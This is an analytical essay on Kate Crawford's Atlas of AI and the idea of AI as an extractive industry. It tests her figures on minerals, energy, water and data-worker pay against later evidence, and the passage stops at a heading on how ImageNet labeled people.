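# Kate Crawford's Atlas of AI and the view of AI as an extractive industry

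## Crawford's argument and the tracing of one Amazon Echo

Kate Crawford, born in 1974, is an Australian academic who studies the social and political effects of artificial intelligence. In 2017 she and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute in New York, which researches those effects and the concentration of power in the technology industry. She has been a professor at New York University and the University of Southern California, and she is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, so her work is partly about her own employer.

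Crawford's central claim is that AI is an extractive industry. She uses "extraction" to mean taking minerals, labor or data while other people bear much of the harm. Extractivism is an economic order based on this kind of extraction. Critics of mining, oil drilling and export farming in Latin America popularized the term, and scholars disagree about whether it can be extended to software.

The claim took shape in *Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018), a diagram of the life of a single Amazon Echo, the cylindrical speaker that responds to the name Alexa, with an essay in 21 parts. Vladan Joler is a Serbian researcher who teaches at the art academy in Novi Sad. In *Excavating AI* (2019), Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examined the image collections used to train AI systems. She then argued her case at book length in *Atlas of AI* (2021). She and Joler later made *Calculating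 Empires*, a dense chart of technology and power since 1500. The Museum of Modern Art in New York now owns it and put it on display in September 2026, according to AIthropology Lab's *Power, Drawn* (2026).

### The book

In *Mining More Than Data*, Parsons (2021) reported from a public talk that the Echo project got Crawford interested in the wider effects of AI. *Atlas of AI* disputes the idea that AI is weightless and lives in "the cloud". Crawford argues that AI depends on ore, electricity, low-paid work and other people's data to a degree that its marketing hides. She also argues that AI favors those who already have power, and her website describes AI systems as "designed to serve and intensify existing systems of power". These two claims need separate evidence. Hospitals also depend on ore, electricity and low-paid work, but that doesn't show whom they serve.

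The chapters run from the ground upward:

- *Introduction*: Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and was in fact picking up cues from the people around it.
- *Earth*: the minerals, energy and water behind computing, beginning at a lithium mine in Silver Peak, Nevada.
- *Labor*: warehouse workers under close machine supervision, and people who do tiny online tasks for cents.
- *Data*: the collection of photographs and text for training, often without consent.
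- *Classification*: the categories into which training sets such as ImageNet sort people.
- *Affect*: software that claims to read emotions from faces, and the disputed psychology behind it.
- *State*: surveillance and military uses, from the Snowden leaks to Google's work for the Pentagon on Project Maven.
- *Power*: the conclusion, which objects to treating systems such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo as otherworldly minds.
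- *Space*: a coda on billionaires and their private rockets.

Reviewers mostly liked *Atlas of AI*. Crawford's promotional site quotes praise from *Science*, *Nature*, the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and the praise is fairly consistent in what it singles out. Karen Hao, in *MIT Technology Review*, thought the close descriptions of earth and labor made it impossible to go on discussing AI purely in the abstract. The sociologist Beer, in *AI as extraction*, also admired these descriptions but suggested that AI may be too vast for such a wide-ranging treatment, and that the combination of materials may become too hard to hold together. Crawford has conceded part of this. Parsons reports her view that the book is not comprehensive and that "we need many atlases".

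Beer's doubt deserves more weight than his polite phrasing suggests. An author who moves from lithium to face recognition to spaceflight will probably check each piece less closely than a specialist would. The Echo map is a good place to test this because anyone can redo its calculations.

### From ore to scrap

Crawford and Joler open their essay with a scene from an Amazon promotional video. A woman carrying a sleeping child asks Alexa to turn on the hall lights, and the lights come on. They then ask what had to exist for that to happen. They identify three processes, the extraction of material resources, of human labor and of data, and follow them through the birth, life and death of the device.

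The Echo's birth covers mining, smelting, component manufacturing, assembly and shipping. During its life, the Echo sends speech to Amazon's servers, where software turns it into a text query and looks for an answer. The software then checks for signs that the answer worked, such as whether the user repeated or reworded the question, or whether a light went on or a song played. Amazon uses those signs to improve the system. The Echo's death comes early because opening it for repair voids the warranty, and the remains go to a dump.

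From left to right, the map runs from ore in the Earth's crust to waste buried in it. At the top is the user, whose questions supply Amazon with training data. At the bottom is the stock of human knowledge and skill, which developers also use to train their systems. Crawford and Joler regard this reliance on human-made text, images and video as a key difference between AI and other consumer technology.

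Crawford and Joler draw production as a series of triangles, adapted from Marx. Each triangle joins labor power, the means of production (tools and raw materials) and a product. The product of one triangle becomes the raw material of the next. A miner digs ore, a smelter turns the ore into metal, a factory turns the metal into a component, and so on up to the finished Echo. Each stage contains all the earlier ones, so they compare the structure to a Sierpinski triangle, a figure made of ever smaller copies of itself. Someone takes a profit at each stage. The map's labels also list hazards, including toxic gases such as arsine and phosphine, illegal working hours and crowded dormitories. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive at the time, is at the top, and the essay likens him to a pharaoh.

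Crawford and Joler call the Echo's owner a consumer, a resource, a worker and a product all at once. The owner is plainly a consumer, but also a resource because Amazon keeps and analyzes the voice commands, and an unpaid worker because each repeated or reworded question shows the company where its system failed. "Worker" is a stretch for someone who is only using a device at home, and the essay gives no separate argument for "product". Still, the description makes clear that the buyer keeps supplying value after the sale, which the word "customer" leaves out.

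### Checking the sums

The essay compares the daily earnings of workers digging cobalt in the Congo with those of Jeff Bezos. Crawford and Joler cite Amnesty International for the workers' one US dollar a day and Bloomberg for Bezos's average of $275 million a day in the first five months of 2018. The essay correctly says that a worker would need "more than 700,000 years" to match one of Bezos's days, since 275 million days is about 753,000 years.

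But this comparison sets the miner's wage of a dollar against a $275 million increase in Bezos's wealth, mostly in the market value of Amazon shares, which can also fall. The scale of average monthly salaries on the map's left edge, which tops out at $16,200, allows a fairer comparison. The top salary is 540 times the miner's roughly $30 a month, a smaller ratio that is harder to dismiss.

Another figure in *Anatomy of an AI System* is wrong. To show that the pattern is old, the essay describes gutta-percha, a latex from the Southeast Asian tree *Palaquium gutta* that Victorian engineers used to insulate undersea telegraph cables. It says that a mature tree yielded about 300 grams, that the transatlantic cable of 1857 required about 250 tons, and that a single ton took around 900,000 trees. These numbers cannot all be true. At 900,000 trees a ton, the cable would have taken 225 million trees.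 At 0.3 kilograms a tree, a ton takes 1,000 ÷ 0.3, or about 3,300 trees, and 250 tons take about 830,000, so the 900,000 figure must be for the whole cable.

Crawford repeated the error in the book three years later, although she revised the same passage to change the tree's status from extinct by 1883 to "all but extinct". The figure for the lithium in a Tesla battery also changes, from about seven kilograms in the essay to 138 pounds (63 kilograms) in the book, though this may only reflect a switch from counting the metal to counting a lithium compound. None of this ruins the argument, since felling 900,000 trees for one cable is destructive enough. But an error by a factor of about 270 passed unnoticed from the essay into a university press book. It could do so because the quantities in both works are illustrations, and nothing later in the argument depends on them.

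### What a trace can support

A supply-chain trace follows one product from raw material to waste. Its strength is that it connects places people seldom think of together. For example, informal miners off the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung suck tin ore from the seabed and sell it to middlemen. The middlemen mix it with ore from authorized mines and sell it to companies such as PT Timah, the national tin corporation. Timah supplies solder makers, who supply Foxconn. Crawford adds in the book that Foxconn supplies Amazon. The links between companies are specific enough that someone could prove them wrong.

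A trace also shows how little the companies at the end of the chain know about their suppliers. Intel needed more than four years to understand its supply line well enough to be sure that its microprocessors contained no tantalum from the Congo. It had more than 19,000 suppliers in over 100 countries according to the essay, and more than 16,000 according to the book. Crawford notes that Intel and Apple were criticized for auditing smelters but not mines. She is also suspicious of manufacturers who call full tracing impossible, because the claim gives them "a measure of plausible deniability". Intel's case partly supports her, since the company did get an answer for one metal after years of work.

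Because ores are mixed, nobody can say whether a particular Echo contains tin from Bangka, which also limits what the map can prove. Crawford and Joler built a composite from reports on whole industries, such as Amnesty's work on cobalt and a *Guardian* investigation of tin, rather than following a physical unit around the world. They use a single Echo to present this composite.

The composite map also has no totals. Crawford and Joler call a full accounting "almost impossible", yet they assert that a command to Alexa takes resources "many magnitudes greater" than a person would need to flick a switch. To support that, they would have to divide the resources used by the mines, ships, cables and servers among everything these are used for, then divide the Echo's share by the number of commands it handles in its life. They attempt neither step, so the map does not establish the claim, though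 it may well be true.

It is harder to determine how much of this supply chain to attribute to AI. Most of what lies between the two edges of the map would also appear on a map of a television. The Echo runs on wall power, and the essay includes Bolivia's lithium fields through a mobile battery base. Solder, container ships and toxic dumps are common to electronics in general and would still be there if Amazon sold the same speaker without AI. Attributing them to AI requires an estimate of how much mining or shipping happens only because of AI, which following one product cannot provide.

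The authors say that only the vertical part of the map, which shows the taking of human speech, writing and images, is specific to AI. It is also the part that least fits the ordinary meaning of "extraction".

### Whether data is extracted

Crawford and Joler take their vocabulary from two political theorists, Mezzadra and Neilson (2017). In *On the multiple frontiers of extraction*, Mezzadra and Neilson extend "extraction" from its literal sense, the forced removal of raw materials and life forms from the earth, to cases where companies profit from forms of human cooperation and social life that the companies did not create. Data mining is a leading example. People leave traces as they shop, talk and travel, and firms mine these traces for correlations that help predict behavior. Mezzadra and Neilson find the same dependence on something outside the firm in Uber, urban real estate and genome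 research.

Crawford and Joler credit Mezzadra and Neilson with using "extractivism" to name how these operations relate to one another. But Mezzadra and Neilson argue that extractivism cannot be the proper name for the dominant form of capitalism today. They think the word is too closely tied to mines and plantations, and they distrust any account of capitalism that rests on one sector. They want to study how extraction connects with finance, logistics and the exploitation of workers. Their article supports calling data mining extractive, but gives much less support to using extraction to explain a whole industry.

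The word is also tied to a particular political position. An older Latin American left had sought to escape economic dependency through national development or revolution. According to Global South Studies, critics of *extractivismo* rejected "development" itself as a goal.

Eduardo Gudynas, a Uruguayan researcher in that tradition, wants to keep the term narrow. In *Extractivismos*, Gudynas (2018) defines extractivism as the appropriation of natural resources in large volumes or at high intensity, with at least half exported as raw material after little or no industrial processing. He specifies in *Conflictos y extractivismos* that all of these conditions must hold at once, so environmental damage alone does not qualify an activity. Cobalt that leaves the Congo as raw material fits this definition, lithium from Nevada fits only if at least half of it is exported unprocessed, and a voice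 recording does not fit. On this view, even Crawford's phrase "extractive industry" is a mistake, because extraction manufactures nothing. Gudynas suspects that the phrase wins public support by evoking factories full of workers.

His reasons are practical. If every use of nature counts as extractivism, a peasant with a plow does the same thing as a mining company, and politicians who defend mining have made exactly that argument. A later essay, *Extractivismos en América Latina en los últimos 25 años* (Cartas en Ecología Política, 2025), extends the complaint to the terms urban, financial and knowledge extractivism, which lump together very different processes and duplicate the work of established fields such as the study of foreign debt. The essay does not discuss AI, but the objection carries over easily, because privacy, copyright and labor law were dealing with consent, ownership and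 pay long before anyone called data a resource to be mined.

Szeman and Wenzel (2021), in *What do we talk about when we talk about extractivism?*, complain that "extractivism" has come to mean every way in which capitalism generates value, and they ask what analytic function the term still has. They advise paying attention to the material processes involved, as Crawford does in her chapter on the earth. She connects lithium to data by describing the mining behind AI as "both literal and metaphorical". This is candid, but it leaves open how far the moral objections to poisoning a river also apply to collecting data.

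Mining removes ore from the ground, but recording a command does not take away the speaker's voice, and a thousand companies can train on the same novel without using it up. Defenders of the broad sense of extraction reply that people lose consent, control over what becomes of their words, and income. Crawford and Joler give the example of the Royal Free hospital in London, where the AI company DeepMind gained access in 2015 to identifiable records of 1.6 million patients. The hospital still had every record, but Crawford and Joler worried that a private company would own the value of a model built from public data.

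Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias go further and describe data colonialism, a framework they have developed for almost a decade. In *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, Couldry and Mejias (2026) reduce colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets across the world for the benefit of an elite, and a mindset that justifies the seizure. They were answering the historian Quinn Slobodian, who accepts "colonialism" as a loose metaphor at most and worries that it distracts from ordinary capitalism. Couldry and Mejias grant that capitalism still orders the world economy, and say they are tracing its continuities with colonialism. The remaining disagreement is smaller than it looks, because both sides agree that large companies take a great deal and profit from it.

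Couldry and Mejias hold that AI developers now treat almost everything that writers, musicians and artists make as material they may use for training. If the loss is one of consent and income, it matters that some rights holders were being paid by 2025. In May of that year the New York Times Company licensed its journalism to Amazon, the maker of the Echo, for uses that include training. In June, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors in a federal court in California, that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which requires neither permission nor a fee. He ruled that keeping a library of pirated copies was not fair use, and in September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.

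The *Times* license supports the broad view, because it shows that training material has a price and that unpaid use can cost its owner income. The settlement supports it less, because it compensated for piracy, and under Alsup's reasoning a company that buys one copy of a book can train on it without the author's consent or further payment. The license also weakens the case for the word "extraction", since a publisher that negotiates terms and accepts payment has made a sale. "Almost everything" is therefore too strong for large rights holders with lawyers, but it looks about right for people who post on forums or talk to a smart speaker, who have no comparable license to sell and nobody to negotiate one for them.

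## Energy, water and minerals: what has been measured

Crawford's physical claims are easier to check, because companies weigh ore and meter water and electricity. She makes them in the "Earth" chapter of *Atlas of AI*, which begins with a drive to Silver Peak, a Nevada settlement of about 125 people next to what was then the only operating lithium mine in the United States. Pumps raise brine from an underground lake into open green ponds, where the water evaporates in the sun.

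Crawford's worst example is Baotou in Inner Mongolia, where processors refine rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, screens and hard drives. They have filled an artificial lake there with more than 180 million tons of waste powder. She quotes a Chinese industry estimate that refining one ton of these metals leaves 75,000 liters of acidic water and a ton of radioactive residue.

The chapter then covers data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Crawford writes that computing's carbon footprint already matched that of aviation at its height, and she cites a Swedish forecast that data centers' electricity demand would grow about fifteenfold by 2030. Journalists tried to confirm an estimate that a National Security Agency data center in drought-stricken Utah would use 1.7 million gallons of water a day, but the agency at first refused to confirm it, citing national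 security. Crawford says that technology companies guard the energy use of their AI models just as closely.

Few people would dispute that the lake at Baotou is an environmental disaster, but it is an open question how much of the damage to attribute to AI. One figure in the chapter is badly wrong on this point.

### The 660,000 pounds

Crawford puts the carbon dioxide from "running only a single NLP model" at over 660,000 pounds, as much as five cars emit in their lifetimes. NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that handles text. Her source is Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, whose figure is 626,155 pounds of CO2e, or 284 metric tons. (Someone may have rounded that up to 300 tons and converted it back, which gives 661,000 pounds.)

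The figure of 626,155 pounds is for a neural architecture search, in which a computer trains thousands of trial designs to find a better one. The search started from the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The line above it in the same table lists 192 pounds for training a large Transformer once. Crawford's sentence describes a single model but gives the number for the search, so her figure is more than 3,000 times too high.

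Google ran the search, and Strubell and colleagues estimated its emissions from Google's published description, which reported 979 million training steps. A large Transformer needs 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 chips, so the whole search would take about 274,000 hours. At 1.5 kilowatts, with 58% added for cooling and other overhead, that comes to 656,000 kilowatt-hours. Multiplying this by the American average of 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour gives the published total.

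*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) redid the calculation from Google's own records and put the search's emissions at 3.2 metric tons, 88 times less than the earlier estimate. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they included the people who had run the search.

| | Strubell and colleagues assumed | Google used | Effect on the estimate |
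|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained during the search | Large Transformer | Smaller "base" Transformer | 2.3 times too high |
| Batch size (text handled per step) | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8 times too high |
| Chips | Nvidia P100 | Google TPU v2 | 3.3 times too high |
| Overhead for cooling and power | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 times too high |
| Electricity grid | US average | Georgia | Almost none |

The first two rows come from a misunderstanding of how Google ran its search. Google saved money by searching with a small stand-in model and scaling up only the best designs. This accounts for a factor of about 18.7, and would for anyone who ran the same search. The remaining factor of nearly five comes from Google's better equipment. Strubell and colleagues said openly that they used average American conditions. They left the emissions of Google's chips blank because nobody had published how much power the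 chips drew, so the secrecy Crawford complains about contributed to the number she used.

In their 2019 paper, Strubell and colleagues estimated the cost of the search at $44,000 to $147,000 on Google's chips and $943,000 to $3.2 million on P100s. The gap of about twenty times was a warning sign, since the job was supposedly the same.

Both sides were fairly gracious about it. Patterson and colleagues credited Strubell's team with "considerable effort", admitted that the necessary details were scattered in Google's original paper, and thanked Strubell for suggesting that they add data on five large models. Patterson (2023) was blunter in later slides, calling the estimates faulty and suggesting checking results with the original researchers before publishing.

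Strubell and three co-authors responded in *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025). The paper says that the 2019 study was written for specialists who would have understood its scope, and that an author's tweet then brought the table to the press. Journalists, including Karen Hao in *MIT Technology Review*, turned it into a claim about training AI models in general. Oddly, *Misinformation by Omission* repeats the figure of 284 tons without mentioning Google's correction.

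Training the largest models has since produced more emissions than Crawford's disputed figure. Meta reported 11,390 tons for its Llama 3 family, about 40 times as much. Even Patterson and colleagues put the training of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, at 552 tons. GPT-3 was the biggest model on the market when Crawford's book appeared, so her figure was too low for it, although it was far too high for the model in her source.

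Crawford also passed over a better number in the same table. Strubell and colleagues used the logs from one of their own projects, which had taken 4,789 training jobs over about six months, to estimate its carbon emissions. They estimated 78,468 pounds for the whole project, against 39 pounds for training the finished model once. This comparison supports a point Crawford wanted to make, that counting only the final training run leaves out most of the emissions, and it doesn't depend on guessing what another company did.

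### Lithium, copper and gallium

Crawford's lithium figures are mostly about cars. She gives three-tenths of an ounce for a phone battery and 138 pounds for a Tesla Model S, so one car holds as much lithium as 7,360 phones. Using the lower figure of seven kilograms per car in the Echo essay, one car would still hold as much as more than 800 phones. She also says that Tesla uses half of the world's lithium hydroxide.

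Crawford links Silver Peak's lithium to AI through the batteries in phones, laptops and home assistants, and through backup power for data centers. This last use is growing, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centers to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030, according to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. If all of it could run for four hours, it would hold about 0.1 terawatt-hours (100 million kilowatt-hours). Global battery demand passed 1.5 terawatt-hours in 2025 alone, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), so Silver Peak is much better evidence about electric cars than about AI.

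For other minerals the IEA has made estimates for data centers specifically. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, an investor briefing, gives the IEA's figures for 2030 as shares of total demand in 2024:

- copper: 2%
- silicon: 2%
- rare earths: 3%
- gallium: 11%

These shares cover all data centers, including those that store photographs or process bank payments, so AI's part is smaller, but they leave out phones and smart speakers. Rare earths matter most for Crawford's argument because of Baotou, and data centers' 3% share means that nearly all of the demand, and presumably the waste, comes from other uses. The IEA still expects energy technologies such as electric cars, batteries and power grids to be the main source of growth in demand for the key energy minerals.

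Gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, is the exception. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) says that data centers could need up to a tenth of today's supply by 2030, and that China does 95% of the refining. But producers mostly recover gallium as a by-product of aluminum and zinc, so demand from AI is more likely to cause a shortage than to lead to new gallium mines.

A small share can still be a large amount. The 2% for copper is 512,000 tons a year, and the harm to people living next to a mine is no smaller because most of its copper goes into power lines. But the shares are too small for AI to be the main reason the mine exists.

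### How much electricity

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Use by centers built mainly for AI rose by 50%. The agency expects the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity.

This growth is fast, but far below the Swedish forecast in the book. Data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, after their use grew 12% a year for five years, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). These figures imply that they used roughly 235 terawatt-hours in 2019, so the IEA's projection for 2030 is a fourfold rise, compared with fifteenfold in the Swedish forecast. Crawford's comparison with aviation could hold only if it counts networks and everyone's devices as well as data centers. The IEA expects data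 centers to cause about 350 million tons of emissions in 2035, while Patterson and colleagues cite 940 million tons for air travel in 2018.

In a later essay, *Eating the Future*, Crawford (2025) compares AI to a digestive system that takes in media, energy and water and excretes low-grade content. She cites the IEA as saying that AI will consume as much electricity by 2030 as Japan does today. The IEA announcement, *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*, makes that comparison for all data centers. AI is the biggest cause of the growth in their electricity demand, but not the only one.

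The IEA's growth rates give a rough upper limit on AI's electricity use. Data centers of all kinds used about 70 terawatt-hours more in 2025 than in 2024. If AI-focused data centers accounted for all of that increase and their use grew by half, they used about 210 terawatt-hours in 2025. The IEA expects their use to triple by 2030, which would bring it to about 630 terawatt-hours, or two-thirds of Japan's electricity consumption. Both estimates are probably too high, because ordinary data centers were growing too. Crawford also says that "Bloomberg predicts" that AI will need as much power as India, but according to the headline in her footnote, the prediction came from Arm, a chip designer.

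### Ten times a web search

Crawford also writes in her essay, without citing a source, that each query to generative AI uses "at least ten times more power" than a web search. Three months earlier, Luccioni and colleagues had traced this claim to a 2023 remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, who told Reuters that an exchange with a language model likely cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Hennessy was speaking about cost and had no connection with OpenAI. A researcher then multiplied Google's 2009 figure for a search, 0.3 watt-hours, by ten to get 3 watt-hours for a chatbot. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated one or other version of the claim.

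Newer figures are much lower. According to Andersen's *AI and the Jevons paradox*, Google said in 2025 that a text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours after a 33-fold reduction. That is less than Google's 2009 figure for a search, but searches have also changed since then, and nobody outside the company can calculate the current ratio between the two. The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use under 4 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centers consume.

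So "each" and "at least" are wrong for ordinary text. For the heaviest uses, a factor of ten may be far too low. The IEA says that video generation, reasoning and agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. As these uses spread, an average per query becomes less informative.

In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) make a stronger version of Crawford's argument that doesn't depend on the factor of ten. They rely on the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as its engines became more efficient. They were answering Patterson, who co-wrote *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). That paper reports that better models, chips, buildings and locations could together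 cut a training task's emissions 65-fold.

Past evidence gave the optimists some support. Patterson and colleagues point out that data centers' energy use had risen by only 6% since 2010, while their computing capacity grew by 550%. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford acknowledge that similar alarms during the dot-com boom proved false. AI accounted for only 10% to 15% of Google's energy use three years in a row, according to Google Research's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*.

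The evidence since then favors Crawford's side. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025, so efficiency gains have not reduced total use. The paradox also requires that these gains caused the growth, which is harder to establish because nobody knows how much people would have used AI at the old prices. Better models and heavy investment would surely have produced some of the growth anyway.

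### Water and secrecy

The figures for water are poorer. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford report that Microsoft's consumption rose by 34% between 2021 and 2022, to 1.7 billion gallons, and Google's by 20%. These are totals for each company and include much besides AI. They also make the Utah estimate look doubtful, because at 1.7 million gallons a day, one government data center would use 620 million gallons a year, more than a third of what Microsoft used worldwide. The estimate was probably for the most water the site could ever need.

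The IEA's 2025 report estimated that data centers worldwide consume about 560 billion liters of water a year, including water used to generate their electricity. Humanity withdraws around 4,000 cubic kilometers of fresh water a year, roughly 7,000 times as much. Crawford's claim that "aquifers of drinking water are being evaporated" to cool chips can be true only of particular places.

Local figures can also be wrong. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao wrote that a data center Google planned in Cerrillos, in greater Santiago, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. After the blogger Andy Masley challenged this, Hao traced the error to a confusion between liters and cubic meters and issued a correction. In the correct units, the data center's maximum use would be about equal to the population's, which is still a lot of water in a dry region and a good enough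 reason for residents to object.

Mistakes like these are easier to make when companies publish so little, which was Crawford's theme in a *Nature* article of February 2024, "Generative AI's environmental costs are soaring — and mostly secret". She called for companies to measure and report their use of energy and water. (There she put a generative AI search at four to five times the energy of a normal one, less than half of what she claimed a year and a half later.)

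The evidence firmly supports Crawford's point about secrecy. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released from 2010 to early 2025. The share whose developers directly disclosed energy use or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022 and then fell sharply. In May 2025 they also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, and found that 84% of the traffic went to models with no environmental disclosure. Hugging Face, the main website for freely shared models, hosts more than two million, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found environmental footprint disclosures for fewer than 0.2% of them.

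Google's figure for a single Gemini text prompt is better than no disclosure, but it does not cover training, video or agents. Readers also cannot calculate a total from it without knowing the number of prompts.

### Memphis

Crawford's essay warns that AI threatens to push past what "electrical grids, mines, and water tables can withstand". Even with a 3% share of world electricity, data centers could strain local grids because they are large and tend to cluster. According to slides from the IEA (2025), a large data center today uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. The largest under construction would use as much as 2 million households, and the largest announced would use as much as 5 million.

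Grid constraints currently often delay data centers. The IEA estimated in 2025 that they could delay about 20% of the data center capacity planned worldwide by 2030. A big new customer may raise electricity prices where supply is tight and utilities have to build more, but it can lower prices where there is spare capacity by sharing the fixed costs. The effect on prices depends on these local conditions and can't be inferred from a global percentage.

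Developers who don't want to wait can burn gas on site, as Elon Musk's company xAI did in South Memphis, Tennessee. Crawford writes that its Colossus data center, built in 2024, reached the limit of the local grid, and that the company installed gas generators that emit nitrogen dioxide and formaldehyde. The people nearby are mostly Black and already had high rates of asthma and other respiratory disease. xAI ran turbines for about a year, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment, before the county health department granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025.

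The asthma predates Colossus, so it is not evidence of what Colossus did. Measuring the harm would require air readings near the turbines from before and after they started, along with several years of health records. Still, adding a new source of pollution to a neighborhood with so much lung disease is hard to defend, and most of the people who use xAI's products live somewhere else. Colossus fits Crawford's definition of extraction, in which others bear much of the burden, better than Silver Peak does. It is also clear that the turbines' power is used for AI.

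More data centers may come to use on-site gas plants, as in Memphis. The IEA expects such plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. By 2026, however, only about a fifth of the American projects it tracked by satellite had begun clearing land or building.

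## Workers, training sets and labels: field studies and inspections

The "Labor" chapter of *Atlas of AI* draws on visits and conversations, including Crawford's guided tour of an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, in October 2019. Many of the workers she met wore knee braces, wrist guards or elbow bandages, and when she remarked on this, her guide pointed to vending machines stocked with painkillers. The guide also explained twice why the workers didn't need a union. On her way out, she passed a screen of messages in which workers complained about sudden schedule changes and missed birthdays.

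### The rate

Amazon's "rate" is the number of items a worker must pick and pack in a set time. Abdi Muse directs the Awood Center, a Minneapolis group that supports East African workers. He told Crawford that Amazon fired people whose rate dropped three times, no matter how long they had worked there. Workers described skipping bathroom breaks to keep up. After protests, Amazon's representatives in Minnesota agreed to discuss many other complaints, but by Muse's account they said "the rate is our business model".

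Crawford's source for this is Amazon's opponent in the dispute, and she toured only one building. One also can't tell from bandages how often people get hurt, or why. But later evidence supports her. In *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), staff of the US Senate's labor committee reported that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the industry average, and that an internal Amazon study had linked speed to injuries. Amazon rejected the report and said the internal study was wrong. In 2023, Minnesota passed a law that requires warehouses to disclose their quotas and forbids quotas that prevent bathroom breaks.

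AI's share of the blame is less clear. Crawford traces the rate to Frederick Taylor's stopwatch and to an 18th-century inspection house where supervisors could see every worker at once. An employer could enforce a similar quota with a barcode scanner and a spreadsheet.

One statistic in the chapter was already out of date when the book came out in 2021. Crawford writes that 94% of new American jobs between 2005 and 2015 fell outside full-time, salaried employment, and cites the economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger. In 2019, Katz and Krueger concluded that the share of Americans in such work had probably grown by one or two percentage points, not the five or so they had estimated earlier.

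### Paid by the task

Data work, the paid labeling, checking and writing of training material, is much more closely connected to AI. Crawford's main evidence on pay is an International Labour Organization (ILO) survey of 3,500 people in 75 countries who did small online tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. She reports that a substantial number earned less than their local minimum wage, although most were highly educated. According to the ILO's report, *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work* (Berg and colleagues, 2018), workers averaged $4.43 for each paid hour in 2017. When the ILO included the unpaid time they spent looking for tasks and qualifying for them, the average fell to $3.29 an hour and the median was $2.16.

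The ILO recruited people by offering the survey as a paid task on the platforms, so it missed workers who had already quit. It also relied on workers' own estimates of their hours, and not all of their tasks were for AI. The survey is good evidence that pay on these platforms was low, but weaker evidence of what AI companies paid.

In his book *Platform Extractivism*, published in October 2026, the Yale sociologist Julián Posada looks more closely at one country, Venezuela. He interviewed 38 data workers and analyzed web traffic and the instructions that workers received. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that he chose Venezuela after a colleague noticed how much of the traffic to data work platforms came from there. He had funding to travel, but the pandemic forced him to do the research online.

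Posada (2026), in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, describes a Venezuelan couple, María and Rogelio, who had left for Colombia because of the economic crisis, lost their livelihoods there in the pandemic and gone home. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on the platform Hive and labeled cars, signs and buildings on a computer the government had given to schoolchildren. He eventually earned 18 cents. Rogelio, a computer science teacher, then made just over $2 on his first day, and soon both parents and both children were working. In December 2020 they earned $20 in one day labeling objects in apartments for a task called "Beast Mode". Within months the task had vanished and pay had dropped sharply. By the summer of 2021 they could no longer earn the $5 a week that Hive required for a payout.

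Some of the workers in Posada's study earned as little as 50 cents an hour, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026), and most did not know whom they were working for. That is very low pay by American standards, but Venezuela's legal minimum wage was worth only about $2.50 a month after the government raised it in May 2021. At that rate, five hours of data work paid as much as a month at the minimum wage. Private employers generally paid more than the minimum, and no platform guaranteed full-time hours. Even so, the work was probably better than what many Venezuelans could find nearby, and María and Rogelio told Posada that they were grateful for it.

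The platforms may have exploited the family even though the family was grateful. A labeled street scene is worth the same to a self-driving car developer no matter who labels it, and the price was low because the workers had so few alternatives. The family also bore the loss when the tasks ran out. This fits Crawford's definition of extraction reasonably well, though a ban on such work would have left the family poorer.

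Thirty-eight interviews cannot establish average pay or how common child labor is, but they can show how an arrangement works, including things a questionnaire would probably miss, such as a child doing much of the labeling. Posada also picked Venezuela because it was unusual, so his findings may not apply to India or the Philippines, which had large outsourcing industries before data work arrived.

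As models improved, developers began to need people who could write and grade difficult material, and Hendrix notes that doctors and lawyers now work on gig-style terms too. Mercor, an American company that recruits such experts, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. Crawford argued in 2021 that fair pay would make AI more expensive and less "efficient". Higher pay does raise costs, but developers evidently accept them when the skill is scarce. Low pay therefore seems to result more from who has bargaining power than from a technical requirement of AI, which is close to Crawford's own view of the economy.

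### How ImageNet came to label people

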